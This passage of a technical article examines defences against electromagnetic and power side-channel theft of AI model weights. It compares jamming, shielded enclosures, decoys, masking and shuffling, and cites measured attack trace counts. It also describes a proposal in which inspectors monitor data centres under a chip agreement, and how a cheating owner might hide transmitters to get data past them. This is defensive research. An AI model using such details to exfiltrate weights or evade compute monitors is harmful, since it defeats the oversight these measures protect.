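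That figure applies to a listener outside the building, who is about equally far from all the machines. Someone standing one metre from the target, with 100 similar machines 10 metres away, receives a hundredth as much power from each neighbour as from the target. The neighbours' combined power then equals the target's, so the ratio is 0 dB. Neighbouring machines therefore give the least cover against an insider or a planted sensor, which fences and shielded rooms also do least to stop.

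An eavesdropper may also be able to tell neighbouring accelerators apart more easily than the arithmetic implies. *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985) considered hiding a computer terminal among many others in one room and reported that experiments had shown this was "not a real solution". Each terminal radiated most strongly at certain frequencies, which differed even between two units of the same type, so an eavesdropper could pick one out. Accelerators are very different from terminals with picture tubes, so the result is weak evidence of how well noise cover would work in a data hall, but it is a reason to take measurements there before relying on it.

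Machines that share a job can even make it more visible. When a company trains one model on thousands of accelerators, the accelerators usually update the weights at about the same time, so the brief dips in their current add up. Unrelated jobs would dip at different moments and partly hide one another. Noise therefore hides what one chip is calculating better than it hides a job that occupies the whole site.

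### Jamming

Radio noise needs far less power than noise in the electricity supply, because an accelerator's radio emissions are so weak. However, the law limits radio noise. According to Kuhn, by 2005 most industrialised countries had made CISPR 22 a legal requirement. This international standard limits radio emissions from computers to protect other people's reception. The stricter of its two classes allows a field of about 32 microvolts per metre at 10 metres, in any 120-kilohertz band between 30 and 230 megahertz. In free space, a source of about 3 nanowatts per band would reach that limit. Equipment used only in industrial settings may emit more.

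Noise from a source built into a server counts toward the same emission limit as the server's own emissions. Suppose the server already emits a tenth of the permitted power, all of it useful to an eavesdropper. The noise can then have at most nine times that power, and the eavesdropper can compensate by collecting about nine times as many traces. Van Eck wrote that manufacturers already had trouble meeting the limits and that, for radio interference, adding noise was "the worst imaginable" type of solution. A separate jammer is a radio transmitter, so national rules on who may transmit on which frequencies also apply to it.

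Jamming can also disrupt useful equipment. The GPU signals that Xiao and colleagues used to reconstruct architectures span a band about a gigahertz wide. The Wi-Fi router that reduced ModelSpy's accuracy at close range covered only part of that band. A jammer built to cover all of it would probably work better, but could knock out nearby wireless networks. This would matter less in protected areas under the draft SL5 standard, where wireless devices are already banned.

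An aircraft that jams a radar risks attracting a missile. A data centre doesn't have this problem, because its address is public and an eavesdropper gains nothing from learning that a jammer is there. But if the jammer runs only when a sensitive model is running, or only beside certain racks, an eavesdropper can use it to work out when and where to listen. An operator can avoid this by jamming continuously across the whole area, though this uses some extra electricity and causes more interference.

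### Jamming inside an enclosure

In a May 2026 proposal, MIRI's technical governance team puts the jammers inside a metal enclosure, which keeps most of their noise from reaching others. MIRI suggests this may also ease the legal problem but does not examine the law.

The proposal deals with a data centre whose owner may be cheating on a hypothetical agreement between countries to limit the use of AI chips. Inspectors would check compliance by monitoring the data centre's network cables, but the owner could hide transmitters in the servers to get data past the monitors. MIRI assumes that the owner will exploit any gap but does not want to be caught, since a single discovery would defeat the whole effort to cheat.

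The example design surrounds groups of eight racks with sheet metal. Jammers inside point at the racks, antennas listen for signals that should not be there, and inspectors make unannounced visits. The jamming would normally drown out these signals. To prevent this, the inspectors can pause the jammers for moments too brief for a hidden transmitter to exploit, or give the listening equipment the noise pattern so that it can subtract the noise.

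The design tolerates a small leak instead of trying to stop every bit. For a hidden sender, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most

S = P × a / J,

where P is the strongest signal the sender can transmit without detection, a is the fraction that gets through the shielding, and J is the power of the jamming at the receiver. Combined with the formula for channel capacity, this limits how fast the sender can transmit. To keep a channel one gigahertz wide below 1,000 bits per second, S has to be below about −62 dB. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each would take more than three years to leak.

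MIRI estimates that the parts for each group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The design came from a three-week research project, and MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before trusting it.

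The capacity limit also applies to accidental leakage, because a signal that nobody designed can't carry more information than the best-designed signal of the same power and bandwidth. P is then the power the accelerators emit, which the operator can measure. The limit already allows for averaging. When S is far below 1, capacity is roughly proportional to S, so making the noise 100 times stronger makes the same information take at least 100 times as long to leak.

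However, a limit of a few thousand bits per second is too high for short secrets such as encryption keys, so a company that wants to protect them should aim for a lower one.

If the jammer is inside the enclosure and the eavesdropper is outside, the metal weakens the signal and the jamming equally. The formula's a then cancels out of the ratio between them, so an operator can't add the full shielding figure to the full jamming figure.

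Much of MIRI's argument relies on deterrence, which doesn't apply to accidental leakage. A listening antenna can catch a hidden transmitter, but it can detect almost nothing from an eavesdropper who only receives. A hidden sender also can't react quickly enough to use a pause in the jamming, whereas an accelerator leaks all the time, including during the pause. A site worried about accidental leakage should therefore leave the jammer on and subtract the known noise when it needs to listen.

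MIRI suggests inspecting the enclosure by switching on a jammer inside it and measuring how much of the signal gets out. This method is useful against both dangers. An operator could use the same test to find worn door seals before an eavesdropper exploits them.

### Silence

A missile battery can switch off its radar and still track aircraft using data from another radar. An accelerator cannot avoid leaking this way, because the arithmetic that leaks is the work its owner wants done, and another accelerator doing the same work would leak too.

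Silence also gives a data centre too little protection for its cost. A radar crew can get most of what it needs from 20 seconds of transmission at the right moment, but a commercial model earns money by answering requests all day. Running each accelerator for only a tenth of the time means an eavesdropper needs ten times as long to collect the same number of traces, but the company needs ten times as many accelerators to serve the same customers.

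Scheduling makes more sense for a small amount of very sensitive work. An operator could run an unreleased model only in shielded racks, and only when no visitors or maintenance staff are nearby. Technicians could search the area for sensors before each run. The operator could also move the model between servers at random, much as radar crews drive away after firing. If 100 servers take turns, a sensor beside one of them records about 1% of the runs. Moving the model works only if it needs few servers, because a popular model runs on all of them at once.

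Query limits instead restrict how many traces an attacker can collect with known inputs. Suppose an AI service allows each customer 100,000 tokens a day. The model makes one pass for each token it writes, so a customer who wanted 2 million passes would need at least 20 days. The limit has to count tokens rather than queries, because a single long answer can involve thousands of passes. It does little against someone with many accounts, or against an insider who can see other customers' requests.

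Reusing stored answers so that the accelerator never runs the same request twice would help less, because an attacker does not need identical inputs. *Exploring Power Side-Channel Challenges in Embedded Systems Security* (2024) describes averaging measurements made with different inputs and the same encryption key. A model's weights likewise stay the same from one input to the next.

The operator can protect keys better by changing them. A new key makes the eavesdropper start again, and replacing one is far cheaper than retraining a model. Cryptographic hardware can also stay idle except when it has to unlock something, which gives the eavesdropper fewer operations to record.

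Going silent can give information away, because a drop in power draw shows when users have left. The operator can hide the drop by running meaningless work on the accelerators as a decoy, but this takes a lot of electricity. A rack that would otherwise average 60 kilowatts uses about 350,000 extra kilowatt-hours a year if it draws 100 kilowatts all the time.

### Decoys

A radar decoy gives a missile a false position. A false data centre would do little to hide a real one whose address is public, but an accelerator can run dummy computation to make it harder for an eavesdropper to tell which part of a recording matters. *Electronic Protection* (2006), a chapter in a security handbook, includes deliberate deception among the measures that can help against electronic eavesdropping, but warns that they require careful planning.

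Dummy operations inserted at random moments make it harder for an attacker to line up traces. Suppose they shift the operation that handles a secret into any of four time slots with equal probability. Each slot then contains the operation in only a quarter of the traces, which cuts the correlation to about a quarter. According to Standaert, the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about 16 times as many. A better method of lining up the traces would undo part of that increase.

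*Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) tested this defence on encryption. With three random instructions added, the attack needed more than 500 traces. According to the paper's prediction, about 100 instructions would make that number massive. The attack still worked with enough traces, because the right operation fell in the same slot often enough and the dummy instructions behaved like any other noise.

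Dummy computation may hide an architecture better, because the memory traffic of a second network on the same GPU overlaps with that of the real one. Xiao and colleagues suggest this defence and cite earlier work in which it reduced electromagnetic leakage from GPUs. They did not test it against ModelSpy, so it is unclear how well it would stop software trained on recordings of overlapping networks.

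The main difficulty is the amount of computation a convincing dummy needs. A radar decoy can be cheap because it only has to transmit like a radar, not detect anything. A dummy network has to read from memory and multiply numbers much as a real one does, so it takes up a similar share of the accelerator. Running one full-sized dummy for every real inference would roughly halve the useful output. Smaller dummies need less computation but may be easier to tell from the real network.

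A missile that hits a decoy is used up, so the attacker has to fire another, but an eavesdropper fooled by a dummy still has the recordings and can analyse them again under a different assumption. Even plausible false weights would not fool a thief for long, because running the stolen model would soon show that it doesn't work.

### Spread-spectrum clocks

Some radars hide by spreading their signal over a wide range of frequencies. GPUs already have a similar feature, spread-spectrum clocking, which varies the chip's clock frequency slightly to reduce interference with other equipment.

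Spreading a tone's power across frequencies makes it easier to pass an interference test, because the test measures the power in one narrow band at a time. If the power is spread evenly over 100 such bands, each contains 20 dB less than the original band did. The total power stays the same, so a receiver that covers many of the bands can still collect much of it.

Xiao and colleagues found that the spread signals remained detectable from several metres away. They model the spread clock as many separate tones, with the GPU's memory activity changing the strength of each one. Information about the architecture is therefore present across the whole band, so an eavesdropper has more frequencies to search for a quiet one, and a jammer has to cover them all.

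A radar benefits from spreading its signal because its own receiver is matched to the waveform and the enemy's is not. A GPU's owner doesn't need to receive its emissions, so spreading them gives the owner no such advantage.

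## Computing so that emissions do not depend on the weights

An accelerator's signal reveals the model's weights only because the numbers inside the chip depend on them. A designer can change those numbers without changing the model's answers, whereas a radar crew can't remove the direction from a radar's signal. Cryptographic engineers have protected the keys in smart cards this way for more than 20 years. Their two main methods, masking and shuffling, leave the signal as strong as before but reduce how much it reveals about the key.

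### Splitting a weight into random shares

Masking splits a secret value into random parts, called shares, before the chip computes with it. Suppose a chip uses whole numbers from 0 to 255 that wrap round, so 255 + 1 gives 0. To protect a weight of 77, the chip draws a random number, say 200, and calculates the other share, 133, because 200 + 133 = 333, which wraps round to 77. For the next inference it draws a new random number, perhaps 15, and the shares become 15 and 62. Each share takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, whatever the weight is, so neither share alone contains any information about the weight.

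The chip can multiply each share by the input separately. With an input of 3, the first share gives 600, which wraps round to 88, and the second gives 399, which wraps round to 143. Adding 88 and 143 gives 231, the same as 77 × 3. A fully masked chip does not add the two results until the model's final output, because adding them earlier would produce a number that depends on the secret.

Correlation power analysis fails here because the attacker can't predict either share. Extra traces don't help, since the average signal from one share is the same for every possible weight. But the two shares together determine the weight, so an attacker can try to combine the leakage from both in a second-order attack. Noise makes this much harder. If the signal-to-noise ratio for each share is 0.01, the ratio for the combination is roughly 0.0001, and the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces.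 Masking adds much less protection on a chip with very little noise.

A third share makes the attack harder again, but it also requires many more multiplications. In deeper layers the inputs also depend on secret weights, so a fully masked chip splits both the weight and the input into shares. One multiplication becomes four with two shares each, and nine with three. *Double Strike* (2026) describes masking as provably secure, but with this quadratic growth in computation.

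### Why neural networks are expensive to mask

Additions are easy to mask because the chip can process the shares separately. It can't do this for nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Suppose the input to that step is −2, split into shares of 5 and −7. Processing the shares separately gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 0. The chip has to find the sign of the sum without adding the shares.

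Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu built the first neural-network accelerator with masking (*MaskedNet*, 2019). It finds the sign with a chain of 19 small lookup tables, which work through the shares bit by bit and use a fresh random bit at each step.

Signs caused another problem, because a neural network normally needs true positive and negative numbers, while ciphers mostly use arithmetic that wraps round, as in the example with 77. MaskedNet splits the inputs instead of the weights, by subtracting a random number from each pixel of the picture. The difference is positive about 75% of the time if the pixel's value is in the upper half of its range, and about 25% of the time if it is in the lower half. The sign of a share therefore indicates which half the pixel's value is probably in, which makes the numbers inside the chip partly predictable again.

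Floating-point numbers, which many models use, are even harder to mask. Suppose a chip stores three significant digits and splits a weight of 0.5 into 1,000.2 and −999.7. It rounds the shares to 1,000 and −1,000, which add up to 0 instead of 0.5. To avoid this, designers have to split the bits of each number and mask every step of the arithmetic. Even addition involves shifting one number's digits to line up with the other's, adjusting the exponent and rounding, all of which are nonlinear.

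The best evidence on the overhead of this approach comes from Falcon, a digital signature scheme that uses floating-point numbers. *Masking Floating-Point Number Multiplication and Addition of Falcon* presents the first masking scheme for both operations. Karabulut and Aysu (2024), in *Masking FALCON’s Floating-Point Multiplication in Hardware*, found that a masked multiplier took 5.4 to 43 times the circuit area and cut throughput by a factor of 2 to 440, depending on the design. Chen, in *When Masking Multiplication Isn’t Enough*, recovered a Falcon key with only around a thousand power traces even though the multiplications were masked, and concluded that additions need masking too. This matters for neural networks because they perform about as many additions as multiplications.

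Researchers have therefore mostly masked networks with whole-number weights, and *Beyond TVLA* (2026) warns that even this adds substantial overhead. Whole-number models may also need masking more, because they lack the rounding that hid some weights in simulations by Qaiss and colleagues.

### What masking has achieved on small chips

Dubey and colleagues tested MaskedNet on an FPGA running at 24 megahertz. Their network recognised handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, with about 2.9 million single-bit weights.

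An attack succeeded with about 200 traces when the random numbers were switched off, but failed with 100,000 when they were on. With the random numbers on, a second-order attack still succeeded with about 3,700 traces. Dubey and colleagues note that their board had little noise and that every attack would take more traces in a real setting. Masking blocked the simplest attack, but their results don't show that it would keep a determined attacker out. Brosch and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no higher-order attack on a neural network was known, which overlooks this one.

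The protected design took 2.3 times as many clock cycles and used 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the FPGA's basic building blocks. To limit this overhead, Dubey and colleagues left the sign bits unmasked and used balanced logic for them, which is designed to draw the same current whatever the data. They could still detect the sign after about 40,000 traces.

The same team then masked every operation of a single-bit network in *BoMaNet* (2020). *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) reports that this protection requires 5.9 times the circuit area and 3.5% more time. BoMaNet's design isn't directly comparable with PermuteV's, because BoMaNet started from a much smaller circuit.

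Masking can also work in software. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues designed masked operations for small embedded devices and proved that they remain secure when combined into a network (*Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, 2022). They reported that inference took about two to five times as long as without masking.

### Shuffling

Shuffling leaves the numbers unchanged but randomises the order in which the chip handles them. If a chip computes 64 products in random order, a given weight comes up at a given moment in only one trace out of 64. As with dummy operations, the number of traces an attacker needs rises with the square of that number, here by a factor of about 4,096. Brosch and colleagues say this quadratic rise makes an attack difficult even on a network with only tens of neurons.

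Shuffling delays an attack but does not rule it out, because the chip still handles the true weight in every run and an attacker with enough traces can succeed. Neither shuffling nor masking does much to hide how long a layer runs or how much memory it uses, so the architecture may still leak.

PermuteV is a small processor that shuffles the steps of a program's loops. Narkthong and Xu built it on an FPGA running at 50 megahertz and tested it on sums of 16 to 64 products, not on a whole model. Each product was a known input multiplied by a secret weight, as in a neuron.

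Recovering a weight in a 16-product sum took between 22 and about 1,100 traces on the unprotected processor. On the more strongly shuffled of two PermuteV versions, Narkthong and Xu's attack recovered only four of the 16 weights with a million traces, even when they supplied the correct values of all earlier weights. Without those values, the attack recovered only the first weight. Shuffling protected longer sums better, which is encouraging because a neuron in a real network often adds up hundreds or thousands of products.

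One weight always remained exposed to the attacker who had help, because the running sum ends at the same value in every run, whatever order the products are added in. Its earlier values depend on that order.

The stronger version increased the number of lookup tables in the test system by 6.4%. Narkthong and Xu call the slowdown negligible because the loops contain the same number of instructions as before, but they don't report timing a complete network. *ShuffleV* (2025), an earlier processor that shuffles individual instructions, ran a small complete network, and inference took 0.4% to 26% longer, depending on the settings.

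Shuffling clearly adds less overhead than masking. But a test with a million traces is modest, since BarraCUDA collected up to 20 million from a small GPU.

Some defences that need even less computation have done worse. MACPruning, for example, randomly ignores less important parts of the input so that the chip skips some multiplications. *Double Strike* reports breaking defences of this kind.

### What researchers have tested on GPUs

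The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues describes several attacks on GPUs, but the masked accelerator it cites as a defence is custom hardware. It describes the overhead of masking and shuffling only in general terms, such as higher latency. It also says that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, remain largely unexplored in side-channel research.

BarraCUDA proposes masking and shuffling but does not test them. It also suggests starting each running sum from the neuron's secret bias instead of zero. An attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of guesses from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion for 16-bit numbers. This adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't work for the 8-bit network that Horvath and colleagues attacked on the Orin Nano, because the biases there are in a different format.

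Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, doubt that the standard methods suit GPUs or Google's TPUs. Shuffling relies on a chip doing its calculations one after another, but these chips do many at once, which leaves less to reorder. They argue that masking needs hardware changes that a buyer can't make.

Masking a large model would also strain the chip's memory. For a one-terabyte model, the chip would need a terabyte of fresh random numbers each time it re-split all the weights, and would have to read two terabytes of shares instead of one terabyte of weights. Splitting the inputs, as MaskedNet does, needs far fewer random numbers, but the chip still reads the true weights from memory. Nobody appears to have published measurements of either approach on a data-centre GPU.

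Kurian and colleagues trained several versions of each layer of a model for Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for small devices. The versions have different weights, but any combination of them gives nearly the same accuracy. The chip runs a randomly chosen version of each layer for every inference. With two versions of each of ten layers, there are 1,024 possible combinations.

The largest test used an EfficientNet with three versions of each of its first two layers. Inference took 3.2 times as long, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%. Across all the networks tested, inference took between 2.6 and 5.6 times as long.

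Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a statistical test that compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 indicates a leak. In a small digit-recognition network, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101, while the first layer's barely changed, from 155 to 152. They explain that much of the first layer's signal depends on the input, which their method doesn't protect.

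With eight versions of each layer that differed much more from one another, the second layer's highest score fell to just above 4.5. However, that test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, which by itself would roughly halve the score. Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover any weights, so it is unclear how many more traces a thief would need. A thief would also need only one version of each layer to have a working model.

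### What encryption leaves exposed

Encrypting a model's weights in storage, in memory and on the links between chips protects them from someone who copies a disk or taps a cable. But an ordinary accelerator can't multiply encrypted numbers, so it decrypts the weights first, and its power draw and electromagnetic emissions during the arithmetic depend on their true values.

Encryption also doesn't hide when a chip uses its memory. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers narrowed the possible architectures of AlexNet to 24 by observing a custom accelerator's memory accesses, even though all the data was encrypted. Encrypting memory would probably do little against ModelSpy for the same reason.

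Some cloud companies offer a broader form of protection called confidential computing. The hardware isolates a customer's data from the cloud company's own software and can prove to the customer which software it is running. This helps against a hacker or a dishonest administrator who controls the server. But Thiergart and colleagues note in the draft SL5 standard that commercial products exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A sensor beside the chip doesn't alter the software, so it wouldn't change the proof.

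The draft standard calls for stronger isolation, in which data stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator and the accelerator can block access from the rest of the server. The data is still unencrypted during computation, so the draft's tamper protection and shielded racks remain necessary. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to involve accelerator manufacturers at the design stage.

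### When the adversary owns the device

Masking and shuffling make most sense for a model inside a product that the adversary can buy, such as a drone or a camera, where shielding offers little protection. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues expect either defence to hinder such an attacker significantly. These products often run small models on simple chips, for which researchers have already built and tested both defences. Shuffling adds less overhead, but masking is backed by mathematical proofs, which may matter for critical uses.

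In a guarded data centre, however, if masking doubled the work of each inference, the company would need about twice as many accelerators to serve the same customers. By contrast, MIRI estimated that the parts for its enclosures and jammers would add up to no more than about 0.5% of the price of the racks. Brosch and colleagues also say that masking is unnecessary against attacks that measure a chip's overall power draw if the chip multiplies more than 15 weights by the same input at once.

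Masking could still protect the weights from a sensor inside the enclosure, but an insider who can plant one usually has easier ways to steal a model, so this threat is a weak reason to redesign all the arithmetic. The case for masking is stronger when a developer installs its model on a customer's servers, because the developer doesn't control the guards or the shielding there.

Even in a guarded data centre, masking is practical for the hardware that handles encryption keys, because keys are short and ciphers don't use floating-point arithmetic. Narkthong and Xu say most processors for small devices already include cipher hardware designed to resist side-channel attacks.
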